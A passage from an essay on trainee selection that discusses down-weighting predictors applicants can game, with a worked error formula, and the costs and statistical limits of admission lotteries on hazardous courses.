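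Another option is to rely less on predictors that people can manipulate. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a decision-maker can make more accurate decisions by committing to give such data less weight than a regression recommends. Suppose applicants' honest scores match their ability exactly and have a standard deviation of 1. Applicants also differ in their knack for tricks, which varies just as much and has nothing to do with ability. If the staff put a weight of w on the score, each applicant responds by adding w times that knack. (The average gain doesn't matter, because the staff can subtract it.) The average squared error in estimating ability is then

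(1 − w)² + w⁴

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (most accurate) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (stable under retraining) | 0.32 |
| 1 (as if nobody used tricks) | 1.00 |

Most of the gain comes from allowing for gaming at all, since an analyst who kept retraining the model would reduce the error from 1.00 to 0.32. To reduce it to 0.29, staff have to keep the weight at 0.59 and keep rejecting the weight of 0.74 that a regression on the new data gives, even though 0.74 looks correct on the latest records. If they followed the regression instead, the weight would eventually settle at 0.68.

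The result assumes that people learn nothing from the effort they put into raising their scores. If training for a predictor builds skill, giving it more weight may produce better trainees, even if it doesn't produce the most accurate estimates. A swimming test in a diving course is a good example, because the easiest way to do well is to learn to swim. The Air Force's cap on flying hours follows the same logic by giving no credit for hours that seemed to add little skill. When two predictors are similarly strong, staff should prefer the one on which applicants would find it hard to raise their scores without getting better at the job.

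### Wasted places and dangerous courses

The lottery is the design most likely to meet resistance. A place on a hard course may be expensive, an unprepared trainee could injure himself or a teammate, and an applicant who loses the draw to someone with a lower score has an understandable grievance.

The best reply is that a lottery near the cut loses very few graduates. In the lottery described above, the staff give 30 places to people with an average 39 percent chance of graduating instead of people with a 42 percent chance, so about one fewer person graduates each year. The staff also learn how people they used to reject perform. Many organisations already admit people below the cut through waivers, which use up places in the same way, but the staff learn less from them.

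But this reply is most convincing when the lottery is least informative. To learn whether the ranking works, the staff would have to include lower-ranked candidates in the draw. If the lower half of the draw had a 20 percent chance of graduating instead of 36 percent, the staff would need about 65 results from each half to detect the difference, which would take between four and five years. The program would also lose more than three graduates a year and put weaker candidates into hazardous training.

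The lottery also could not show that admitting lower scorers was safe. If one trainee in 200 normally suffers a serious injury, staff would expect fewer than one such injury among 75 lower scorers, even at twice the usual risk. Staff should therefore set medical and safety minimums using other evidence and hold the draw only among people who meet them. On some courses, they could admit lottery winners to a classroom or simulator phase first and send on only those who do well. Staff would then learn how low scorers perform in a simulator, but not how most of them would perform in an aircraft.
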